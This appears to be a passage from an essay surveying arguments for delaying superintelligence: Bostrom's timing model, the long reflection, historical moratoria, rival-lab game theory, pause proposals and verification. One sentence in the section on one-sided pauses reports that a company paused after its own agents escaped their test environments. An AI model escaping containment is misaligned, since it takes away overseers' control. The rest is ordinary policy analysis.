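which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is easy to misread because it comes from comparing an immediate launch with permanent abandonment, when the more realistic alternative is to launch later. The calculation also assumes that people care only about the average number of years they would live. Bostrom acknowledged that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

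### A break-even for one year's delay

Around 62 million of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people die each year, or about 0.75%. Suppose that superintelligence would stop people dying if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. If it came a year later, another 0.75% of the population would die before it could save them. By this rough estimate, a one-year delay is worthwhile for people now alive if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

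The precise threshold is slightly lower, because people who die during the delay might have died in the launch anyway. If the launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, the threshold is about 0.6 percentage points.

If a year of safety work removes a tenth of that 20% risk, the two-point fall saves 166 million lives on average and the delay loses about 50 million, so waiting is clearly better. If the risk is only 5% to begin with, removing a tenth of it saves about 42 million lives and the delay loses 59 million, so waiting a year does more harm than good.

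Slow clinical trials would not change this result much. With a year's delay, every cure would still arrive a year later, and a different 62 million people would miss them. But if the cures could prevent only half of all deaths, the threshold would halve. The calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born, and it counts a death that a developer causes as no worse than one that a developer fails to prevent, which many people would reject.

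### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's fuller model finds the best launch date rather than judging a single year. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r as safety work proceeds. If the launch happens after t years, the average person can expect to live for another

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

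years. The first term counts the years people live while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the long life that follows. The total is highest if people launch when the remaining risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), or at once if it is already below that.

These are some of the best delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports:

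| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best when the risk is high and safety work progresses fairly slowly. A short delay is enough if the work goes very fast, and if it goes very slowly, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime.

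One input makes these delays too short. Bostrom set m₀ at 2.5% a year because a constant death rate of 2.5% gives an average of 40 more years of life. But the relevant rate for a delay of a few years is the actual death rate, which is 0.75%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using 0.75% in his formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to about eleven years, and people would launch at a risk of 6% rather than 19%. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since people now alive would grow older and die at a higher rate as they waited. With a death rate of 1%, the best delay is about nine years.

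Bostrom tried several other changes. In the same case, if people care 3% less about each successive year, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best delay falls to zero. If people also value each extra year of life less as they have more of them, the best delay is 1.1 years.

Bostrom then dropped the assumption that safety work proceeds at a steady rate. Researchers can test a finished system directly and use it in their work, so he expects a burst of safety progress just before launch. In his example, they remove about 30% of the remaining risk in the first 0.3 years. If the system is five years away, the best pause once it exists is about nine months with an initial risk of 20%, and 1.3 years with an initial risk of 50%. If people could also control how quickly the system arrives, the best plan in either case would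 be to get it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the burst of progress, for which he gives plausible reasons but no measurements.

When he added safety tests, the best plan was to launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working if it fails, rather than to set a fixed date. He also observed that the best date differs between people. Someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one. Giving priority to the worst off would therefore mean launching earlier.

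The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, read Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom wrote that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He had planned to cover the interests of future generations but set that aside. He also left out digital minds and treated timing as something that somebody can control. Still, the paper's slogan recommends moving quickly towards the capability, and readers will take that as advice.

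His model has only two outcomes, success and extinction. It leaves out futures in which everyone survives but a mistake about values becomes locked in, which is a more important omission for the question of deliberation. It models a safety pause, so people who want time to decide what to do with a safe superintelligence would need a different model.

They would also lose far fewer lives by waiting, because most of the harm from delay in Bostrom's model comes from ageing and disease, which superintelligence would already have cured. He calculated that if people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, postponing superintelligence for 50 years would do less harm than a ten-year delay does at current death rates. A civilisation that used superintelligence for medicine but left other stars alone could reflect for a long time without people dying because of the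 delay.

### Risks that accumulate and risks at a transition

Some risks grow with the time people are exposed to them. Ten years in a world with nuclear weapons carry roughly ten times the risk of one year. Other risks come once, when people take a particular step, and launching superintelligence is the usual example. Bostrom called the first kind state risks and the second kind step risks in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Ord later called step risks "transition risks".

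An accumulating risk makes waiting more dangerous if the transition would have reduced that risk. A transition risk is a reason to wait only if people use the time to make the transition safer. Otherwise, they bear the accumulated risk and then the whole transition risk.

In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk of the transition to AGI against existential risk from all other sources. Suppose the other sources pose a risk of h per year, which a successful transition would end. Waiting then improves humanity's overall chances as long as each year cuts the transition risk by more than h times the probability that the transition would succeed. This is the same break-even rule as before, with existential risk in place of the ordinary death rate.

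In Ord's example, the other risks come to 1% per century, so h is 0.01% a year, and that substitution makes the threshold 75 times lower than for people who count only those now alive. If the transition risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 50 years. If the other risks came to 10% per century, it would be about 29 years. So a total utilitarian should usually be willing to wait much longer for a safe transition than someone concerned with the present generation.

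Binder was surprised by how easily a transition risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also noted that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. Safety techniques might fail to reduce existential risk if they persuade these actors to launch when they would otherwise have held back.

A pause can also raise the transition risk. If chips and algorithms keep improving while a ban stops developers from training larger systems, capability could jump suddenly when the ban ends, and society would have had no practice with intermediate systems. During the ban, people would remain exposed to misuse of existing AI. Bostrom thinks systems just short of superintelligence are more likely to raise death rates than to lower them quickly, because weapons spread faster than medicines get through trials. He takes this as a reason to keep a late pause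 short.

### Could a halt make the thinking worse?

Larks, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, has argued that the long reflection might damage the reasoning it is meant to improve. People reason well partly because they suffer the consequences when they don't. A firm that misjudges its customers loses money, and an army that misunderstands its weapons loses battles. A civilisation that gave up growth, conflict and expansion would lose these checks. Japan closed itself to most of the outside world for over two centuries, and Larks could think of no great advance that resulted.

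One objection is that commerce and war teach people about the physical world, not about right and wrong. Larks replied that some moral questions depend on facts, since it is hard to judge the value of freedom without knowing what people do with it. Larks also argued that practical work trains habits, such as following a chain of logic, that people can apply to moral philosophy.

Larks also worried about which ideas would spread. A belief can succeed because it helps people deal with the world, or because it is enjoyable, marks them as virtuous or gets doubters punished. A halt would weaken only the first of these advantages. Without growth, people could gain only at each other's expense, so they would have more reason to use moral arguments to fight over resources. Larks thought universities already suffer from this more than businesses do, because academics depend heavily on their peers'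 opinion. Migration could provide some check, since people tend to leave societies that treat them badly, but a society that lives off its neighbours can also be pleasant to move to.

Larks is convincing about practical knowledge but less so about morality. Slavery was profitable for thousands of years, and competition did little to show slave owners that it was wrong. The argument also depends on the reflection stopping growth, which Larks admitted was not clearly part of the proposal. Ord expected most kinds of progress to continue.

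Growth could continue for a while within the solar system. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Sun produces nearly twenty trillion times as much. If energy use grew by 3% a year, people would need the Sun's entire output after about a thousand years. A ban on interstellar settlement would therefore leave plenty of room for growth during a reflection of a few centuries. Over a 10,000-year reflection, growth in energy use would have to stop or become extremely slow, and Larks's objection would be much stronger. Larks preferred that people reflect while they grow and settle space. That would keep the checks, but it would also let people take the irreversible steps they were still thinking about.

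### Would a paused technology restart?

These calculations all assume that a delay ends when it should. Bostrom warned that a short moratorium could become what he called a "permaban", apart from the danger that the body enforcing it might make itself permanent. In November 2026, writers on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, disagreed about how likely a permaban is.

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 30 November 2026) argues that a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a period in which money and interest drain away. According to wolajacy, AI progress has two fundamental sources, which are Moore's law (the long-run improvement of chips) and growing investment. Investment depends on momentum and market sentiment, so an AI winter would leave only Moore's law to drive progress. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse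 than even a moderate existential risk.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, took the other side on 10 November in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026). She thinks the risk of not starting again for an extremely long time is low. She compared people who worry about it to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is as good as its supporters believe. In her view, those who worry also assume that present society is much more capable of acting than future societies will be.

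Both could be right. An AI winter might last for decades without being permanent, and if chips kept improving, restarting would become cheaper every year. But a winter would still be very bad for people now alive. If a one-year pause turned into a twenty-year one, at least 15% of them would die before it ended. A total utilitarian would give little weight to the extra 19 years unless they brought other risks.

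Even a small chance of permanently abandoning superintelligence, however, is a serious drawback. For people now alive, a 1% chance that it never arrives is about as bad as 16 months of ordinary deaths. For future people, if abandonment would forfeit most of humanity's potential, a 1% chance cancels out the benefit of cutting extinction risk by one percentage point. That condition is debatable, since people might settle space without superintelligence. It still matters a great deal whether Grace's "low" chance of abandonment means 5% or 0.1%.

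Bostrom described how a pause could go on indefinitely without anyone choosing that. A swimmer who intends to get into cold water can keep deciding to wait another minute. Likewise, each generation of healthy, middle-aged leaders might prefer to put off the launch for a few more decades. A law requiring developers to prove their systems safe could have a similar effect, because nobody knows how to prove this. Competition would normally end such a pause, as American warships ended Japan's isolation in the 1850s, but a worldwide pause would leave no outsiders to end it.

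Supporters of a pause differ about how long it should last. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares favour a global ban with no fixed end, but they still think it would be "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they deny that the choice is between now and never. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, described a plan for a global pause that would ideally last for decades, but that people might "fortify" so that it could last indefinitely, in which case never restarting would count as success.

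Other designs make it easier to resume. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defended a pause in which a single company stops training more capable models, moves its staff to safety research and products, and resumes if its rivals do not stop too. The company would keep its researchers and its income, so it would lose less of the momentum that wolajacy worries about. Keeping that momentum would be much harder in a worldwide pause of several decades, because most of the original researchers would retire before it ended.

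## How a delay could be agreed and enforced

Starting a delay may require the same choices that its supporters want to postpone. Stocker raised this problem in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* in 2020. MacAskill and Ord wanted humanity to make itself safe first and reflect afterwards. But the danger of nuclear war comes mainly from politics, so removing it might take a global government, or one state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. People would want the reflection to answer questions like whether to create either. MacAskill also hoped the people reflecting might have augmented intellects, and Stocker thought they might need far longer lives to care about a result thousands of years away. Both would mean altering human beings before anyone had decided whether that was wise.

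The objection is weaker where humanity can become safer through steps it can later reverse. For example, governments that set up an agency to inspect nuclear weapons can also close it. The objection is much stronger for superintelligence. Binder assumed in his model that a successful transition to AGI would end the other existential risks. If humanity needs that transition to reach existential security, it will have taken one of the largest irreversible steps before the long reflection begins. People could still pause for safety before the transition and reflect for longer after it, but they could then deliberate only about questions that were still open, such as who should own other galaxies.

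Stocker also doubted that an agreement to reflect would hold. Someone who expects a great reward for being first to explore the galaxy has a selfish reason to break the agreement. If others suspect this, they have less reason to keep waiting for a result that may never come, which makes a breach even more likely. Stocker concluded that only authoritarian institutions could stop people from acting on such incentives.

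### Hanson's argument

Robin Hanson pressed the attack in 2021 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. His argument has four steps:

1. People's small choices are correlated, and within a few decades they often add up to changes that nobody could reverse except at enormous cost.
2. Preventing this for centuries would take coordination far stronger and more intrusive than preventing a few particular disasters, such as nuclear war or a pandemic. It would deserve the name "world government".
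3. People who lived in a society that allowed only the changes needed for philosophical discussion would get used to it, and many would come to think it ideal.
4. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could veto any proposal to end it, and it might continue forever.

The car is an example of the first step. People bought cars individually for decades, and cities were arranged around them without anyone voting for it. A country that wanted to go back would have to rebuild its suburbs.

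The fourth step is easy to underestimate. If 200 governments must all agree to end a reflection, and each independently has a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is only about 13%. Repeating the vote every ten years might not help much, because a government that refused once would probably refuse again for the same reasons. Grace's point about forgetting doesn't solve this problem, since Hanson's static society might remember the technology but no longer want it.

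Ord had dealt with part of this in *The Precipice*, in a passage that Hanson quotes. He guessed that humanity could best reach existential security with the "bare minimum" of binding international constraints needed to stop people in one or two countries from jeopardising everyone's future. He thought a world state with a single point of control might raise existential risk by leading to global totalitarianism or locking in bad values. Ordinary life would also go on during his long reflection, so no one would need to prevent the slow changes in Hanson's first step.

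This is a good answer for acts that are few, visible and expensive. Interstellar probe launches are likely to be all three for some time, but technology tends to get cheaper. If the cost of a launch halved every 20 years, it would fall to about a thousandth in two centuries, and a rule that once bound three space agencies would have to bind thousands of companies and clubs. The bare minimum would then grow towards the government Hanson describes.

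Another possible reply is to forbid only what can't be undone and allow everything that is merely very hard to undo. Hanson has answered that if an action counts as reversible no matter how hard it is to undo, it isn't clear that anything short of extinction is irreversible. The narrower ban also lets values drift. After 10,000 years of ordinary life, the people who finished the reflection would want very different things from those who started it, even if no one had left the solar system.

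Hanson's argument therefore seems decisive against a centuries-long freeze on all irreversible change, which is close to what MacAskill described in 2018, but it has little force against banning a short list of acts for a few years. Hanson conceded that people could perhaps slow a few specific changes for a while, to gain time to think about especially important decisions.

### Recombinant DNA, edited embryos and Antarctica

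Scientists and governments have agreed to limited delays before. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until researchers understood the hazards better. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would splice in DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours. No law backed the request, but no laboratory is known to have ignored it.

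The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They kept a few experiments off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health made similar precautions a condition of its grants. The next year, a team in San Francisco broke the rules by using a DNA carrier that the agency had not yet certified. The team said it had destroyed the results. The agency began to relax the rules in 1979, as the feared harms had not appeared.

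Several conditions favoured this moratorium. Few laboratories could do the work, they mostly relied on public money, and they lost little by waiting seven months. Berg had already postponed an experiment of his own, so he was not asking rivals to stop while he carried on. Commercial pressure was slight, since Genentech, the first big company in the field, opened only in 1976. The organisers of Asilomar also kept ethics and biological weapons off the agenda, so they could end the pause once they agreed on safety measures.

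Heritable gene editing has been harder to hold back. An international summit in Washington in December 2015 declared that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate. The summit had no power to enforce this, and nobody had the job of deciding when a consensus existed. The US Congress went further the same month and barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials involving such pregnancies.

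He Jiankui announced the birth of the edited twins less than three years later, on the eve of the second summit. A Chinese court jailed him for three years in December 2019, by which time a third edited child had been born. In March 2019, a group of 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for a moratorium of a fixed length, perhaps five years, which governments would declare openly. Governments never adopted it in that form, but the breach led to firmer rules. By 2020, about 75 countries prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos and none clearly permitted them. China made the practice a crime in 2021.

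At the start of 2026 no country had openly authorised a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but the pressure now came from companies rather than individual scientists. In 2025 investors put tens of millions of dollars into start-ups that hoped to make edited babies possible, while three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year ban. The delay has partly worked. It failed to stop one determined scientist, whom few people were watching, but others did not rush to follow him. A single breach was also survivable because it affected three children rather than the whole species.

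The Antarctic Treaty put a dispute over territory on hold without settling it. Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlap. Twelve countries signed the treaty in December 1959, and it took effect in 1961. It let countries keep their claims, but Article IV forbids new ones and provides that nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim. In 1978 Argentina arranged for a pregnant woman to give birth at its Esperanza base. Her son became the first person known to have been born on the continent, but under Article IV his birth did not strengthen Argentina's claim.

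The Antarctic Treaty's freeze on territorial claims has held for 65 years, partly because countries would gain little by breaking it when nobody has yet found a way to make much money from the land. The treaty also lets its main members inspect one another's stations at any time, and a station on the ice is hard to hide. But critics already suspect Russia of looking for oil under the guise of research.

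A 1991 protocol to the treaty bans mining and includes something like Hanson's veto. Until 2048, only a unanimous vote of the treaty's decision-making members can change the ban. After that, a conference can adopt an amendment by a large majority, but it takes effect only if every state that had a vote in 1991 ratifies it. If the amendment hasn't taken effect within three years, any country can leave the protocol by giving two years' notice. One of those states can therefore block a change to the ban, but it can't keep other countries in the protocol forever.

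A similar agreement for space could let countries explore and build there without gaining any right to what they find. It would be easiest to sign before anyone knows who will win the race. AI is a less promising case than any of these because many organisations work on it, the commercial stakes are enormous, much of the progress happens out of sight, and a single breach might be irreversible.

### Would rivals rather wait?

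People often describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Carlsmith argued in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026) that this may be too pessimistic. He is a philosopher at Anthropic but was writing only for himself. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if the rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%. Rushing makes sense if the rival is rushing. But if the rival is waiting, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and winning may not be worth that.

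Carlsmith didn't say how much each country values the different outcomes, so some numbers are needed to see how the game works. Suppose your leaders value extinction at 0, a world order they lead at 1, one the rival leads at 0.5, and a shared one at 0.75. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of being first. The average results for your country are then:

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
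|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| **You rush** | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Your country does best by doing whatever the rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but are each tempted to settle for a hare. With these numbers, your country should wait if it is more than about 46% confident that the rival will wait too. Stocker's spiral of suspicion occurs below that level, but above it confidence can build on itself in the same way. That is why Carlsmith warned that assuming the other side will defect could be self-fulfilling.

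The result depends on both countries believing in the danger. Leaders who put the risk of rushing alone below about a third would rush even if they were certain the rival was waiting. Carlsmith acknowledged that such leaders might not want a mutual slowdown at all, which makes the situation worse than either game. Evidence about the risk may therefore matter as much to an agreement as any inspection scheme.

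### One-sided and conditional pauses

Carlsmith distinguished restraint that one actor can practise alone from restraint that depends on others. A developer in front can "burn a lead", slowing down only while it remains ahead, or drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. Neither option needs a treaty or puts anyone in charge of the world's AI. But a lead of a few months allows a delay of only a few months, and the developers who stay in the race remain as dangerous as before.

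Most of the dispute that began on LessWrong in October 2026 was about what a company should do if its rivals keep going. Alexander preferred the global pause described earlier, his Plan A, but wanted a backup. Under his Plan C, the companies that take safety most seriously would get as far ahead as they can, then pause together and use their joint lead for safety research. They would release a superintelligence at the last moment before less careful rivals caught up. Waiting until then would let them do the research with systems just short of superintelligence. He called the plan dangerous but found it hard to think of a better one for a world that can't stop the race.

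The "SURA" in his title stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", his name for the view that careful companies and countries must stop regardless of what their rivals do, and that employees of those companies should quit. He thought this would wreck Plan C and do little or nothing to help Plan A.

Irving answered that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In the pause Irving defended, a company stops first and resumes if the others don't follow. Irving thought a promise to stop once everyone else does was not clearly easier to ask of a company. A company that makes such a promise has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have met the condition, and companies seldom act on that kind of evidence. A company that stops on its own can define the pause to fit its own teams and projects, and adapt the definition as others join.

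The value of campaigning for one-sided pauses depends on how much it raises the chance of a global pause and how much it lowers the chance of survival without one. Nobody has measured either. If the chance of survival is 90% with a global pause and 50% without one, a campaign that raised the chance of a pause from 20% to 25% would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of survival without a pause by less than about 2.7 percentage points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agreed that a good share of humanity's chances lie in Plan C. But he expected reasonable forms of SURA to help Plan C too, though he was unsure.

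Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Plan C amounted to the same thing as the cruder ambition to beat China. In both, people who are sure they are the good ones rush to build something dangerous before the bad ones can. He thought a rule was a poor one if every side could apply it to itself and disaster would follow when they all did. Alexander replied that he had put a mutual pause first all along, and that wanting everyone to disarm doesn't commit a country to giving up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quoted this reply and suggested comparing the situation to a militia that plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterwards. Pace argued that the government should arrest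 the militia as well as the cartels.

Alexander's comparison overlooks an important difference: a country's nuclear weapons can deter an attack without being used, whereas a developer in Plan C eventually has to release its system. Buterin's rule doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't cover what a careful company should do if others are certain to break it. Irving's version seems the most useful of these because it tests whether rivals will break the rule. If rivals follow, the company has started a coordinated pause, and if they don't, it has lost some time.

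According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's leaders wrote that the company paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". It paused after its own agents had escaped their test environments. This shows that a leading company can stop over safety concerns about its own systems, but not that its rivals would do the same.

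### Could the United States slow down first?

*Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026), a study for Forethought, argued in October that the United States can slow down without China overtaking it. The risk of being overtaken is the usual objection to a slowdown by American companies. Parrack meant running research below full speed while continuing to deploy AI, for instance by capping the computing power that companies use for research. He assumed that a slowdown was justified on safety grounds and considered only national security.

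He estimates that the American lead in research is a few months, but that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which he thinks makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. That would mean research speed grows with roughly the square root of computing power. If American labs gave up their research lead, they could still keep pace with China using a fraction of their chips. Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States put in the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else.

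Parrack also thought that rushing saved less time than it seemed to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. And a lead is worth little if China can steal the models or train its own on their outputs, so time spent on security protects that lead.

His case is persuasive for a slowdown of a year or two but weaker for a long one, because the chip advantage may not last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the AI Futures Project, argued that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then to try very hard for an international deal. He thought American companies should resume only if China seemed determined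 to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. This is similar to Irving's pause, with countries in place of companies.

The argument that Americans would stay ahead is unlikely to appeal to China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expected China to refuse any deal that put it permanently in second place, and proposed threatening its trade to encourage a mutual deal. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) also treats reciprocal Chinese restraint as essential. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who said that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. The article also reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said the United States could not have a moratorium without losing the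 competitive edge to China.

In the stag hunt above, each side would cooperate only if it valued a shared order fairly highly. If China expects the slowdown to leave it with 0.5 rather than 0.75, waiting is worth only 0.45 to it, less than the 0.5 it could expect from rushing alone. A deal that keeps the American lead intact may therefore stop China from cooperating when it otherwise would have.

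### Checking that a rival has stopped

Suppose leaders on both sides would rather pause if they could be confident that the other was pausing too. A working group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday asked whether they could hold such a pause for at least ten years. The group's answer, which Weinberg (2026) describes in *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?*, is that they could do so by changing the chips. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models, and would gradually replace existing ones with chips that can only run approved models. Anyone who stole the new chips would have no practical way to train with them. People could keep using the AI they already have, so they would give up less by pausing.

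Carlsmith thought that reliance on a few chip suppliers gives those enforcing a pause real leverage, but that better algorithms would weaken it by letting developers do more with the same chips. Outsiders cannot easily monitor or prevent research on algorithms. If such research halved the computing power needed for a dangerous system every year, a hidden cluster would need only about a thousandth as much after ten years, so enforcers would have to detect smaller and smaller violations.

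Carlsmith also distinguished "red-lighting", which just stops progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. Green-lighting is harder to organise among countries that don't trust one another, because inspectors may need to see a developer's secrets to judge its system. It also tends to concentrate AI development, and the power it brings, in the hands of whoever gives the approval. Carlsmith thought a world government with a monopoly on force might be undesirable even if it greatly reduced the risk from AI. He was more hopeful about rules within one country, where the state can already require a company that wants to open a nuclear plant or fly passengers to show first that it can do so safely.

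### Bills, waiting periods and agreed limits

Support for slowing AI development grew quickly in the second half of 2026. Over the summer, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded by proposing domestic rules, which they thought could come before a treaty. Slower American progress would also slow China somewhat by leaving it less to copy. In an October poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

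The furthest-reaching proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI. The same month, Casar said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. Either ban would bind all companies in the United States at once, so none would fall behind another by obeying. But the United States would still be pausing alone until other countries passed something similar.

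In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day version voluntarily. Amodei still considered stopping altogether infeasible and undesirable.

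The delay from this would be modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Even if the delay grew in proportion to the wait, delaying superintelligence by a year would require a wait of nearly six months for each AI model. The required wait is probably longer, because each extra day of waiting added less delay in these results. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand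 Canyon. After seeing the 14-day figure, he changed the lower speed from 50 km/h to 85.

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each one. Their reason, quoted in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This goes further than an ordinary safety pause, since a system could do exactly what its makers intend and still exceed the limit.

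Their suggested measure, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. It shows how well a model, before its later training, predicts the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity on private computer code that it keeps out of training. The score was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1, so the people setting a limit would have to be precise.

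Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and several objections. Each company measures itself on its own code, so their scores are not comparable. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Kaplan thought this might be more dangerous. Two of OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o and o1, have the same score of about 0.904, but Anthropic's index of general capability rates them at 127 and 142.5. A developer could have made that improvement without getting any closer to a limit on perplexity.

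Companies could fix the first problem by testing every model on the same hidden text. The second is harder to fix, because any single measure gives developers a reason to improve whatever it misses. Kaplan's reply also raised the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which neither of OpenAI's essays mentions. Evaluators could notice a jump in ability that the agreed score missed, and rivals would have more reason to believe them than a company's report on itself.

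## How much of the reflection AI could do

Humanity would give up much less by waiting if ten thousand years of thinking took ten months. Stefan Torges's *How long is the long reflection?* (Forethought, November 2026) traces how MacAskill's original estimate of 10,000 years gave way to much shorter ones, mainly because people expect AI to do much of the thinking. His impression is that people who work on the question now take estimates of weeks or months seriously. They also expect such AI sooner than they used to. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had "really changed" his view and took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years.

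### A century of thinking in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring fast intellectual progress. They estimated that human research effort was growing about 4% a year. AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work, was on course to grow about 25-fold a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run it was growing about 2.5-fold. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does only a small share of it, but once AI does as much research as humans do, the total grows nearly as fast as AI's part.

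MacAskill and Moorhouse calculated that total research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over a decade, or nearly double every year, to produce a century of progress in that time. They allowed for diminishing returns, since researchers make the easy discoveries first and people working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. In their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, and produces more than 300 years of progress. Even if slow experiments and scarce equipment raised the requirement for a century of progress to 10,000-fold, the growth in this scenario would be about a thousand times what was needed. They thought a century of progress in a decade was more likely than not.

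Moral philosophy looks like a good candidate for an AI speed-up, because the largest gains are expected in fields that advance by pure reasoning rather than experiments. But philosophers have no way to check their arguments as reliably as mathematicians can check a proof.

Human decisions would also lag behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the situation to living through the last hundred years of technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They quoted Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations and later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

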